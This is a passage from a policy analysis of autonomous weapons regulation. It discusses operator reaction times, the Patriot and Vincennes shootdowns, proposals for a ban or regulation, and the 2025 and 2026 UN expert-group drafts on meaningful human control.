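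ARI could have cited better evidence for five seconds. In a driving-simulator study that Lu and colleagues summarize, few drivers with two seconds' notice got through a hazard safely, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. But in another study, drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a hidden pedestrian hazard as accurately as they did when already in control. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) put the time visually distracted drivers need to regain awareness at about seven seconds. Individual times also vary widely. EE World, a trade publication, reports that drivers in a study by Eriksson and Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over in non-urgent conditions, and that designers need to accommodate that range.

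Probably none of these numbers transfers to a missile battery. An air-defense operator has some advantages over a driver, since a screen can show a track's speed as a number and there is no car to steer. But identification is harder. A driver who sees a truck knows what it is, whereas the operator has to decide whether a symbol labeled as a missile really is one, perhaps by asking someone over a radio, while an enemy tries to cause confusion. The time windows for several tracks can also overlap. If four start together, the operator has an average of 1.25 seconds per track.

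The driving research suggests that two seconds is too short and that more than five is often better, but it doesn't identify five seconds as a threshold. ARI calls the figure a deliberately conservative minimum that does not guarantee oversight, and legislators do pick round numbers for speed limits. But ARI also argues from the Patriot cases that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process a recommendation and override it, which would make its own five-second minimum too short.

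### A sample standard

A regulator could instead require developers to measure how long a check takes on the actual console. The sample below is an invented draft of such a requirement. Its thresholds are placeholders, and a regulator would have to set the real values through trials.

1. Mode display. Every console from which someone can order or stop a launch shows the current engagement mode and launcher status of each battery under its command. Testers freeze exercises at random moments, blank the screens, and ask operators which mode is active and which orders would cause a launch. At least 95 percent of the answers must be correct.
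2. Mode changes. Changing a mode or a launcher's status cannot release a missile at a track already on the screen. Firing at that track takes a separate command, labeled as a command to fire. Testers try every combination of mode, launcher status and track label, and repeat the test after any change to the software or to operating procedures.
3. Maximum workload. The checks an operator must make in a minute may take no more than 42 seconds in total, leaving 30 percent of the time free. Testers time ordinary crews and use a duration long enough to cover 90 percent of checks. Above the limit, the system alerts the commander, who must add an operator or record a decision to accept fewer checks.
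4. Crew training. Crews qualify every six months in unscripted exercises that mix real threats, false tracks and mislabeled friendly aircraft. They must stop at least 90 percent of wrong engagements and allow at least 90 percent of correct ones.
5. Logging. The system records what each screen showed and every command, with times. An office outside the unit's chain of command receives the records of all launches, canceled engagements and exercises.

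Regulators could base some of these standards on existing work. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) notes that researchers in cognitive systems engineering have studied human control and certification for more than 30 years. Freezing a simulator and questioning the operator is already a standard way to measure situation awareness.

If a check takes ten seconds, the workload rule allows four checks a minute, so the battery in the earlier example would breach it with twenty objects on the screen. The training rule sets two thresholds because otherwise a crew could pass by rejecting every label, and would then let real missiles through. The rule uses unscripted exercises because Hawley found that mistakes in later Patriot tests were especially common when events departed from the script.

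In the F/A-18 case, the rule on mode changes would have mattered most. A simplified system with two modes, two launcher states, and a track that the computer either has or hasn't labeled as a missile has eight combinations to test. The real system has more settings, but testers could still list them. In one combination, the system is in automatic mode, the launchers are on standby, and the screen shows a missile label. Ordering the launchers to ready in that state fires a missile, so the standby practice fails the test.

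Certification before contract award could not have caught the standby practice, because commanders adopted it in the field years after the Army had bought Patriot. The sample rule therefore requires a new test when procedures change, though a unit in the middle of an invasion might well skip it.

The display rule might also have helped, by showing the tactical director that the batteries were in automatic mode. The workload limit would probably have changed nothing, since a single track was enough to cause the launch. Good logs might have settled the dispute over what the radar detected, though they would not have saved the pilot.

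The rule on mode changes would have stopped a launch that the director did not intend, but the director believed a missile was coming and might have given the command to fire seconds later. If Central Command's account is right and the command center meant to launch, requiring a separate command to fire would have made no difference.

### The exclusion for time-critical defense

The main objection to ARI's proposal is that it exempts the kind of weapon its main evidence comes from. ARI uses Patriot to argue that supervision collapses under time pressure, but excludes time-critical defensive systems from its five-second rule. ARI also relies on *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), whose cases are the Patriot shootdowns and three airliners lost to air-defense systems.

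The rule would probably have changed neither Patriot shootdown. By the British account, the operators who fired on the Tornado already had far more than five seconds. The battery that shot down the F/A-18 treated the engagement as a ballistic-missile engagement, the kind the exclusion is meant to cover. The certification requirement might not have covered Patriot either, because it applies to AI systems, and ARI distinguishes modern machine learning from Patriot's fixed rules. The criteria of Simmons-Edler and colleagues have the same gap.

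Defenders of binding standards can answer that the Patriot cases are evidence about people as well as air defense. If operators approve whatever the machine recommends when they have no time to check it, lawmakers should require time for review wherever a delay is acceptable. ARI expects autonomous targeting to spread to ground operations and cities, where a target may stay in place for more than five seconds. It quotes the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who argues that a person can often authorize targets without much delay because the weapon still guides itself. Applying the Patriot findings to ground operations is reasonable, but the Patriot cases involve air defense, so the inference still needs evidence from the ground.

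Most requirements in a standard, such as a clear mode display, a properly trained crew and a log, do not delay an interceptor in combat. The rule on mode changes adds a command only when someone changes a setting with a track already on the screen. Lawmakers could therefore exempt urgent defenses from the five-second wait and keep every other requirement, for fixed-rule software as well as for machine learning. They could also limit the exemption to particular threats, so that a battery could fire at once on ballistic missiles but not on slower aircraft. Defenders of ARI's proposal would have to amend it to say all this.

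The waivers are harder to defend. ARI concedes that the military case for autonomy is strongest when an enemy cuts communications, which leaves remote operators unable to approve anything. Commanders would want waivers in that situation, and exceptions can become routine. According to Armed Forces Journal, the Army's official position in about 1985 was that it would not use Patriot's automatic mode. That position lasted until the 1991 Gulf War, and from then until the shootdowns of 2003, automatic engagement of ballistic missiles was accepted practice. Defenders can reply that the Army was free to drop its own policy, whereas a statute would force it to tell Congress, which could make each waiver expire.

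None of these answers gives an operator time to check every label when many ballistic missiles arrive together. Supporters of regulation then have to argue that the automatic mode is worth its remaining errors, and that a commander can decide before the attack begins when to switch it on.

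## The case that wartime pressure defeats better design, so a ban is needed

Supporters of a ban doubt that commanders would save the automatic mode for emergencies. They argue that each side in a war gains by acting faster than the other, so designers remove steps that people used to perform, staffs give each operator more targets, and commanders waive the remaining safeguards. Engineers can fix a confusing display, but in their view the same competition will produce a similar fault in the next version of the weapon, so regulators would always be correcting the previous one.

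### The race for speed

Altmann and Sauer (2017) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that a drone that selects its own targets should beat a remotely controlled one because it reacts faster. A remotely controlled drone has to wait while pictures travel to its operator, the operator thinks, and a command travels back. Other countries would then copy the autonomous drone, and copying it is fairly easy because the autonomy is mostly software.

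In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States would delegate authority to machines only where events move faster than people can react, as in electronic warfare. But he conceded that a rival might delegate more, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete. Work was describing the competitive pressure behind the case for a ban, though as a worry and not as something that had already happened.

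An invented example shows how competition could remove a safeguard that both sides value. Two armies each make their operators check a target before firing. An army that drops the check while its enemy keeps it gains 10 points, and the enemy loses 10. Any army without the check also loses 3 points by shooting down its own aircraft. If both keep the check, each scores 0. If one drops it, that army scores 7 and the other scores −10. If both drop it, the speed advantage cancels out and each scores −3. Each army does better by dropping the check whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if they had kept it. A ban that both obeyed would bring them back to 0. (It would also tempt each of them to cheat for 7 points, which is the usual reply.)

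A better interface can change this result if it saves time. Suppose a clearer screen shortens the check so much that dropping it gains only 2 points instead of 10. An army that drops it alone then scores −1, and keeping it is the better choice whatever the enemy does. The enemy may respond by attacking faster, which makes the remaining seconds valuable again. But a clear mode display takes no time, so competition gives no army a reason to remove it. The argument that wartime pressure defeats better design is therefore much stronger for checks that take time than for clear displays.

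An army whose mistakes mostly kill foreign civilians may count the cost as less than 3 points and drop the check sooner.

Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that militaries also face pressure to keep people involved, because some weapons can shoot their own side faster than anyone can intervene. The US Air Force and Army slowed Patriot down after the shootdowns of 2003.

Altmann and Sauer worry mostly about a larger danger, that two sides' autonomous weapons will react to each other and start or widen a war before anyone can stop them. During the Cold War, sunlight on clouds and a misplaced training tape both produced false warnings of nuclear attack. Officers had at least ten minutes or so to double-check, and they held back. When trading algorithms set off a stock market crash in May 2010, automatic circuit breakers halted it, but an authority had imposed those breakers on every trader. No such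 authority exists between countries at war. A better interface would not help, because nobody would have time to use it. Altmann and Sauer concede that this kind of escalation would not arise against an enemy without such weapons.

They reject a voluntary code of conduct because it would not curb the race for speed. They prefer a binding prohibition, although they admit that compliance would be hard to verify.

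### When a person only approves

Noel Sharkey, a robotics professor who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, to which Altmann and Sauer also belong, approaches the problem through psychology. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, sorts weapons into five levels:

1. A person deliberates about the target before starting an attack.
2. The computer lists possible targets and a person chooses among them.
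3. The computer picks a target and a person has to approve it.
4. The computer picks a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
5. The computer picks a target and attacks with no human involvement.

Sharkey accepts level 1, accepts level 2 if the operator has the time and attention to deliberate, and rejects the other three. Human reasoning can be fast and automatic or slow and deliberate, and stress or hurry easily disrupts the slow kind. Fast reasoning settles on one interpretation and ignores evidence that isn't in view. For example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile to someone who hasn't noticed the wolf going after his goats.

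Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at level 3 and its automatic mode is at level 4. *Meaning-less Human Control*, by Bode and Watts, uses the same five levels and adds that the two can merge in practice. When an engagement runs at machine speed, an operator's approval becomes little more than a brief chance to object.

Sharkey's evidence against level 3 includes Mary Cummings's experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendation was wrong, people who only had to approve it were significantly less accurate. Cummings later argued for certification and against a ban, so she and Sharkey drew different conclusions about the remedy from the same finding.

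The experiment also shows that this fault can occur in peacetime. A designer could then move a weapon from level 3 to level 2 by making the operator choose between targets. Wartime pressure matters because levels 1 and 2 take longer, which gives an army in a hurry a reason to return to the higher-numbered levels.

### What air-defense practice shows

Bode and Watts looked for this drift in weapons that armies already have. They catalogued 28 air-defense systems used by at least 60 states: 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend a wider area, and 6 built to stop ballistic missiles. They recorded how fast each system could respond and how many targets it could handle at once, as rough signs of how little was left for a person to do. Many of the short-range systems respond in about six seconds, and Russia's S-400 can reportedly engage up to 36 targets at a time.

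The idea that wartime pressure pushes militaries toward faster, more automatic weapons fits the history reasonably well. After Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with low-flying missiles in 1967, navies wanted faster defenses, and the US Navy's automatic Phalanx gun entered service about a decade later. But some upgrades have aimed to help operators identify targets. According to its manufacturer, the French Crotale air-defense system gained an infrared camera that lets operators see whether a radar blip is a dangerous aircraft or a toy drone.

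The catalogue is weaker evidence for the second step, because the number of targets a machine can engage does not show how many a staff assigns to each operator. Bode and Watts, who describe the entries as indicative, relied on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and usually could not find out which mode crews used.

The case studies provide more evidence about the third step, in which commanders waive safeguards. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, after the Stark's captain had decided not to fire on it. The United States then loosened its rules of engagement in the Gulf, and fourteen months after the attack the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. Militaries relax their rules after reacting too slowly but tighten them after killing their own pilots. The argument holds only if the relaxing outweighs the tightening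 over time, and five shootdowns are too few to establish that.

The Vincennes case also involved an ordinary design fault. Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, and the old number had gone to a US Navy jet landing on a carrier. The captain did not know about the change. Probably because of this mix-up, the crew reported that the climbing airliner was descending. The frigate USS Sides had the same radar data, and its captain judged that the aircraft wasn't behaving like a warplane.

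Comparing the Vincennes with the Sides resembles the comparison between wartime cockpits, except that the ships differed in both equipment and circumstances. The Sides had no Aegis system, and in Bode and Watts's account it wasn't fighting Iranian gunboats, as the Vincennes and another frigate were. The comparison therefore can't separate the effects of a bad display from those of the stress of battle, which is what the two camps disagree about.

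The Navy then ran a seven-year research project and redesigned Aegis's displays to remove the obvious sources of error. The main faults aboard the Gettysburg in 2024 were different, so the claim that the same fault returns after each repair seems too strong. But new faults still make it harder to write an interface standard in advance.

The best example for the argument is from January 2020, when an Iranian Tor-M1 crew near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner and killed 176 people, hours after Iranian missiles had struck bases housing US troops in Iraq. According to an Iranian commander, who had an interest in defending the force, the air-defense network had warned crews that cruise missiles were coming. The operator asked for permission to fire, could not get through, and had about ten seconds to decide. No display could have given the operator more time. But the time was short partly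 because the battery depended on its own short-range radar, and a link to a wider network could have given the crew more warning and shown them civilian traffic. The Buk launcher that destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 also seems to have been operating without its usual radar and command vehicles.

Bode and Watts conclude from the catalogue and the cases that decades of practice have created an unspoken norm among militaries that a reduced human role is appropriate. They also conclude that operators now supervise the weapon instead of controlling it, a job that is both minimal and impossibly complex. They support the claim about the job better than the claim about the norm, since a list of what machines can do does not show what officers consider appropriate. The Navy's preference for human decisions with Aegis suggests that opinions vary.

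Some of the best evidence for the norm comes from campaigners. In 2012 Human Rights Watch complained that people overseeing Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome had at most a few seconds to accept or override the computer's plan. By 2020 the campaign it had co-founded was writing that both systems seemed to remain under meaningful human control, partly because a person could override them.

Bode and Watts recommend new international law that makes meaningful human control a general duty, rather than a complete ban. Operators would have to understand how the system picks targets, where it tends to fail, and the situation around them. They would also have to be able to question the machine's choice and stop it. Bode and Watts describe these conditions as hard limits on what states may develop. Taken literally, the limits could rule out any mode that fires within six seconds, and so might restrict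 existing air defenses more than some bans would.

### What the campaigners ask for

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) called for a ban on "fully autonomous weapons", but the organization now asks for a mixture of prohibitions and regulations. In January 2026 it urged states to prohibit weapons that inherently lack meaningful human control and weapons that target people. Its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement delivered that September, supported a UN draft with this mixed structure but called for the prohibitions to cover weapons that target people. Two months later, its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed.

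Human Rights Watch (2025) accepts that a person need not direct everything, but wants that person to exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it. It adds that a kill switch helps only if the operator has time to use it. It also doubts that limits on where forces may use a weapon would last. Proponents of cluster munitions used to say that the weapons would be safe against tanks in a desert, but states then used them repeatedly in cities and towns. This is probably the campaigners' best historical evidence that commanders abandon safeguards, although it concerns a rule about use rather than the design of a weapon.

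Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organizations, likewise wants a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. It wants the treaty to prohibit weapons that do not allow meaningful human control, such as those whose area or duration of operation nobody can limit. The treaty would also prohibit weapons that use sensors to target people, "even when used with human control".

### Objections that do not depend on error

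That last phrase belongs to a different argument. If a weapon never misidentified a target, the evidence about operators' mistakes would no longer count against it, but some of the campaigners' objections would remain.

The main objection concerns dignity. Human Rights Watch (2024) quotes the former UN investigator Christof Heyns, who wrote that letting machines decide when to use force on humans "is to reduce those humans to objects". One might answer that an artillery crew doesn't see its victims as individuals either. Heyns would presumably reply that a person at least made a deliberate choice to fire. Better interface design would not settle this disagreement. The objection applies most directly to weapons aimed at people, and hardly at all to an interceptor fired at a missile.

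Another argument for a ban concerns accountability. Altmann and Sauer note that nobody can court-martial a machine, so it is unclear who would be held responsible if an autonomous weapon killed civilians unlawfully. This argument assumes that some wrongful deaths will occur, but it doesn't depend on how often they occur or on whether an interface caused them. Better displays and logs could make it fairer to hold an operator responsible, but they wouldn't help when a weapon has no operator at the moment of attack.

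Strategic stability is a further ground for a ban, separate from error. Altmann and Sauer think cheap swarms that spare an attacker's own soldiers would make striking first more tempting, and this would be true even if the swarms hit exactly what their owners intended. Sauer (2021), in *Stepping back from the brink*, concludes that the strategic and ethical risks outweigh the military benefits. Algorithmic bias, which Human Rights Watch lists alongside dignity, belongs with the arguments from error because better data and testing could reduce it.

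People who oppose autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity can accept everything Cummings or Hawley says about design and still want a ban, but they can't use the Patriot shootdowns as evidence for their position.

### Which weapons a ban would cover

The shootdowns also raise a problem for people who do argue from error. Patriot's crews were nominally in control, so a ban limited to weapons that act without human intervention might not have covered them. A person probably approved the shot at the Tornado but had only the power to stop the one at the F/A-18, so some rules would have treated the two engagements differently:

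| Rule | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban that leaves out existing automatic defenses, as Altmann and Sauer seem to intend | Not covered | Not covered |
| Ban on everything that the US directive calls an autonomous weapon | Not covered | Covered |
| Duties of meaningful human control for permitted autonomous weapons, as Stop Killer Robots proposes | Doubtful | Covered |
| Rejection of levels 3 and 4, as Sharkey proposes | Covered | Covered |

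The campaigners' reply, in the third row, is to pair the prohibition with duties, so that a weapon that escapes the ban must still remain under meaningful human control. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, specifies control over individual attacks, not just over an operation as a whole. Stop Killer Robots would add rules on design, development and use that would require users to understand how the weapon works and where they are using it. A battalion whose director had lost track of the engagement mode would not have met that requirement.

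The reply works less well for the Tornado. Stop Killer Robots defines its subject as weapons that apply force in response to sensors "rather than an immediate human command". A person who presses the button gives such a command, even if they know little. To apply to the Tornado, the duties would have to cover semi-autonomous weapons, as Sharkey's levels do.

The reply is also in tension with the argument it is meant to defend, because the duties would amount to design standards. If wartime pressure defeats design standards, it should defeat the duties too, and if the duties would hold, the case for regulation is stronger than the argument implied. Campaigners can avoid this problem by claiming only that competition mainly removes safeguards that take time. A treaty could then prohibit the modes in which an attack leaves no time for judgement and impose duties on everything else. That would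 prohibit the mode in which Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles in 2003, unless the treaty made an exception for engaging missiles. Such an exception might also have covered the launch that killed Nathan White.

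## The case for banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest

Diplomats call prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest the two-tier approach, and the UN talks already roughly follow it. On 3 September 2026 the Swiss delegate said Switzerland would judge the latest draft partly by whether it kept "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others". According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the US delegate thought the draft did well on that point, although the United States opposes binding rules.

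Supporters think some autonomous weapons should be banned and the rest regulated, because they go wrong in different ways. A drone that attacks anything shaped like a soldier may fire on someone who is surrendering, and a better display won't prevent that if nobody is watching it. A missile battery that fires when someone orders its launchers to "ready" has a fault that engineers can remove. Design rules alone would still permit the drone, while a total ban would prohibit the battery even though its fault can be fixed.

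The campaigners already propose both prohibitions and duties, and they support rules on interfaces. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), the Stop Killer Robots coalition welcomed the paragraph of the UN draft that calls for understandable interfaces and training. It also describes automation bias as a threat to meaningful human control, so bad interfaces are part of its own argument.

### The Red Cross proposal

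The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. It would restrict the targets of the rest and the duration, area and scale of their use.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the ban on targeting people. The ban would cover any autonomous weapon triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, and any whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not seriously endanger civilians or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also expects the weapons to spread to police, who are allowed to use force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

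For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to limit targets to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. These remain military objectives, whereas a civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be a lawful target then but could be full of civilians again by the time a weapon detects it.

This rule addresses a different mistake from the one that killed the Tornado's crew. The operators believed they were firing at an anti-radiation missile, which is a military objective by nature, so the rule would have allowed the attack they thought they were making. The rule helps when an object's status changes, but it depends on the weapon and its operator having identified the object correctly.

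The limits on duration and scale are more useful against misidentification. Take the invented battery again, whose computer mislabels one friendly aircraft in a hundred, and suppose that nobody catches the mistakes. The expected number of mistaken shots is then

mistaken shots = friendly aircraft per hour × hours in automatic mode × error rate

If 20 friendly aircraft cross the defended area each hour and each has a 0.01 chance of being fired on by mistake, leaving the automatic mode on all day gives 20 × 24 × 0.01, or 4.8, expected mistaken shots. Using it only for the half hour when missiles are in the air gives 0.1. Requiring someone to authorize any launches beyond the first four would also limit the mistaken launches if a fault made the computer mislabel everything.

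These limits reduce the harm without requiring the operator to check any labels. But even a limit on duration depends partly on the interface, because somebody has to know which mode is on and switch it off. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had lost track of which mode was on.

### What the December 2025 draft asks for

A Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument" under the CCW. Its mandate left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, contains the wording it had provisionally agreed on.

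The draft defines autonomous weapons much as the US directive does. According to the United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said on 4 September 2026 that a later version of this definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its purpose or primary function. A Patriot battery would then probably fall under the text even in semi-automatic mode, because it also has an automatic mode. This would close part of the gap left by a ban on autonomous modes, but the text would still not cover a weapon that lacks such a mode, even if its operator is equally overloaded.

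The draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of complying with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It also prohibits using them if their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as that law requires in the circumstances. The second prohibition probably would not have covered either Patriot shootdown. A command post that doesn't know which order launches a missile arguably cannot anticipate the effects, but international humanitarian law mainly protects civilians and people who are out of the fight, and it barely addresses shooting down one's own pilots.

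The draft then sets a general requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which it describes as necessary for complying with the law, and lists ways states should ensure it. They should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. They should prevent a weapon from significantly changing its own mission without a person. They should also be able to deactivate it "in a timely manner", or build it to destroy or neutralize itself. The draft doesn't define "timely", though a definition would have mattered to the tactical director in the F/A-18 case.

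Under the clauses closest to a design standard, states should test weapons in realistic simulations, train operators to understand what the weapons can and cannot do, and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". They should also provide "understandable human-machine interfaces", both to keep people accountable and to reduce "the risk of unintended engagements". Unintended engagements can include friendly fire, which the prohibitions mostly do not cover.

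None of these clauses contains a threshold. The draft does not specify who must find the interface understandable, after how much training, or with how many objects on the screen. A tester would struggle to fail any console under this wording, whereas the sample standard described earlier could be used to fail a console that hides its engagement mode.

The verbs also matter, because a later treaty might inherit them. The draft itself binds nobody, even where it says "must".

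| Subject of the clause | Wording in December 2025 | Situation in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war | "prohibited" | Restrictions remained |
| Making or stockpiling such weapons | "shall refrain" | The chair removed the paragraph |
| Operational limits and timely deactivation | "should" | Human control remained, but some practical measures did not |
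| Reviewing weapons after modification | "should" | Missing from the adopted report |
| Training and automation bias | "should" | Still under debate two days before adoption |
| Understandable interfaces | "should" | The related accountability paragraph was still under debate two days before adoption |
| Taking the measures into account in design, development and use | "must" | References to design and development had gone |
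| Investigating incidents that may violate the laws of war | "must" | Accountability measures remained |

Under the December text, states should provide a clear interface, and must take that advice into account when they design the weapon. They therefore have a duty only to consider the measure, which a defense ministry could perhaps meet by producing minutes of a meeting where it was discussed. Ukraine's delegate saw this weakness and, according to the United Nations transcript, asked on 2 September 2026 for "must" in the clauses on data bias and automation bias, since armies already have a duty to take precautions in an attack.

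### What the group adopted in September

The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. In den Bosch called the result monumental. Austria, which wanted more, complained that a few delegations had proposed "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute.

According to Human Rights Watch, the main cuts in the final text removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations, narrowed the scope from all international law to the laws of war, and dropped the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

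The last of these cuts may matter less than it seems. The December draft had already dropped the same requirements, which Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) criticized, but they had returned by July. On 2 September, a speaker for Utrecht University pointed out that other paragraphs already included much of their substance by requiring that people be able to anticipate and understand what a weapon would do. The exception was traceability, and the university suggested that states keep operational logs to address it.

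Losing the references to design is more serious for anyone who wants better interfaces. The December clause on taking the measures into account was weak, but it was the only "must" that expressly applied to weapon designers.

States also failed to agree on modified weapons. At a meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, France listed reviews of modified systems and the technical details of testing among the missing elements. The US delegate said the group had needed more time to decide when and how states should review modifications. The lack of agreement leaves out a common source of new faults, though even the December clause might not have covered Patriot's standby practice, which changed a procedure rather than the weapon.

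Public accounts do not show what became of the clauses on automation bias and interfaces. On 2 September, delegates were still debating automation bias and the accountability paragraph that had contained the interface clause. Human Rights Watch does not list either clause among the cuts, and in den Bosch said that the adopted text contains risk-mitigation and accountability measures. Both clauses therefore probably survived in some form, but neither account confirms their wording. Anyone relying on them should check the final report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

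Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States", for weakening the text. In The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), the head of Stop Killer Robots also accuses the two countries and their allies of trying to weaken it.

The text did become weaker than earlier drafts, but the evidence about who weakened it is less complete. On 3 September the US delegate said that the main remaining work was to make sure the text did not present anything as law that wasn't, and Russia asked for further "fine-tuning". Both positions are consistent with the cuts. Other states also had doubts about particular clauses. The United Kingdom wanted to merge traceability into explainability, and Ukraine and Japan thought the paragraph on manufacture needed more work. Delegations negotiated the wording on human control in informal evening sessions,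 so the formal transcripts don't show who demanded each change. The charge against the United States and Russia is credible, though they were probably not responsible for every cut.

### Two years to elaborate an instrument

The UN General Assembly had already asked in a resolution for the elements to be finished "with a view to future negotiations". At the CCW review conference that November, the argument was largely about whether to use the word "negotiate".

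On 21 November, the treaty's 128 parties agreed to spend the next two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument". Some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to the conference president, Julien Thöni (The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) identifies Russia as the country that refused "negotiate". The parties did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

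Thöni said the process should work out which weapons the laws of war can forbid and which states can regulate instead. The two-tier approach therefore remained, at least as a description of the work, but the conference didn't decide which weapons belong in which tier.

The decision came despite wide support for binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries are in favor, with the United States, Russia and Israel among those opposed. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) gives Stop Killer Robots' count of 130 in favor. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that supported starting negotiations in September, 70 of them parties to the CCW. These figures measure somewhat different things, but even the lowest includes a majority of the parties, which isn't enough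 because the CCW works by consensus.

Some observers therefore want to move the talks elsewhere, as supporters of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did. That could produce stricter rules sooner, but the countries that make many of the weapons might not join. South Africa, which supports a negotiating mandate, warned against leaving the CCW for fear of splitting the effort.

### The case against new binding rules

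Russia argues that the laws of war already apply in full to autonomous weapons and says it has seen no convincing reason for additional preventive restrictions. It expects the weapons to have large advantages that could reduce the harm from their use. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes.

The United States takes a similar view of existing law, according to ThePrint, though in September it sounded more interested in further work. Its delegate praised the group's definition of autonomous weapons and its explanation of human control. The delegate asked for several more years of talks, with subgroups on legal and technical questions and voluntary exchanges about what states do in practice. On this view, diplomats need to know more about a fast-changing technology before they set rules for it.

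Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the text created no new obligations. It reads each "must" as a reference to duties that a state already has, and notes that it never joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war. It does not think human control has to be constant or direct at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also wants to protect research and industry, and rejects any duty to share source code or training data. (That would make it harder for inspectors to check a rule about software.)

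India has a related worry about stigmatizing a technology that is still developing. It has also pointed out that countries face different threats. A state that expects missile attacks has more to lose from a limit on automatic defenses than one that doesn't.

The draft gives these states a fairly good argument. Using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war is already unlawful, so a treaty banning only such weapons would change little. The ICRC partly concedes this when it asks for additions so that the text does not "merely restate" existing law. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would be new, but the final report does not include it.

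Supporters of new rules usually reply that the law places duties on people and states, so someone has to remain in control for anyone to be responsible. One delegation made this argument in the September debate transcribed by the United Nations. A more direct reply for design-induced error is that existing law requires armies to take precautions but doesn't specify how to build a console or how many labels one operator can check.

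Armed services have also already been free to choose their own form of control, with mixed results. Patriot's vague requirement for "positive human control" achieved little, but the Navy used Aegis more cautiously and the Army later gave Patriot a consent switch, although no treaty required either step. A binding rule is worth having if it would make armed services take such steps before an accident. The UN wording on interfaces, at least in its December form, is probably too vague to do that.

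### Who decides what counts as control

The two-tier approach works best for weapons at the extremes. If states adopted the ICRC's ban, they would no longer have to debate which interface an autonomous drone that targets people should have. They could also require a clear mode display on a missile battery without deciding whether to abolish its automatic mode.

The difficult cases are in between, and most of the evidence about design-induced error comes from them. Patriot targets missiles and aircraft in a limited area, and nobody at the UN talks seems to regard it as inherently indiscriminate, so it would normally fall into the regulated tier. But Human Rights Watch objected in January that the draft required human control without saying that a lack of it was grounds for prohibition. If the draft were changed to say so, the definition of control would determine which tier a weapon belonged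 in.

A commander might set the invented battery to fire at fast objects above the airfield for the next half hour, while an operator has ten seconds to stop each launch. Türkiye could say the commander exercised control by setting the limits in advance. Italy described the adopted text as recognizing control that people exercise "directly or indirectly", which seems to allow this interpretation. Sharkey would reject the arrangement because the operator gets only a brief veto. The same battery, with the same software and screen, could therefore be lawful under one reading of the treaty and prohibited under another.

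So for air defense, the compromise mostly turns the dispute into one about the definition. This is still some progress, because researchers can use a simulator to study how long an operator needs to notice a mislabeled aircraft, but not whether to ban autonomous weapons. Negotiators could require a measured minimum of time and information for each kind of engagement and prohibit any mode that gives operators less. They would then have to decide whether to exempt a missile defense that falls short of the minimum.

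The phrase "context-appropriate" postpones that decision. It sensibly allows for the difference between a missile attack and a slow search for a parked vehicle, but it also lets an army argue that no check is required when there is no time for one. Panama regretted that the September report had lost some of the guidance on applying human judgement and control in practice, which might have included a minimum. Negotiators have two years to add one, but Russia, which can block consensus, has already said that each state should choose its own form of control.

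## What the US directive on autonomous weapons requires of interfaces

The United States opposes binding international rules on autonomous weapons, but it has had its own rule about their interfaces since 2012. The rule is part of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023. According to Human Rights Watch, the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The directive is an example of interface regulation, although the Pentagon wrote it and enforces it.

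### Three requirements

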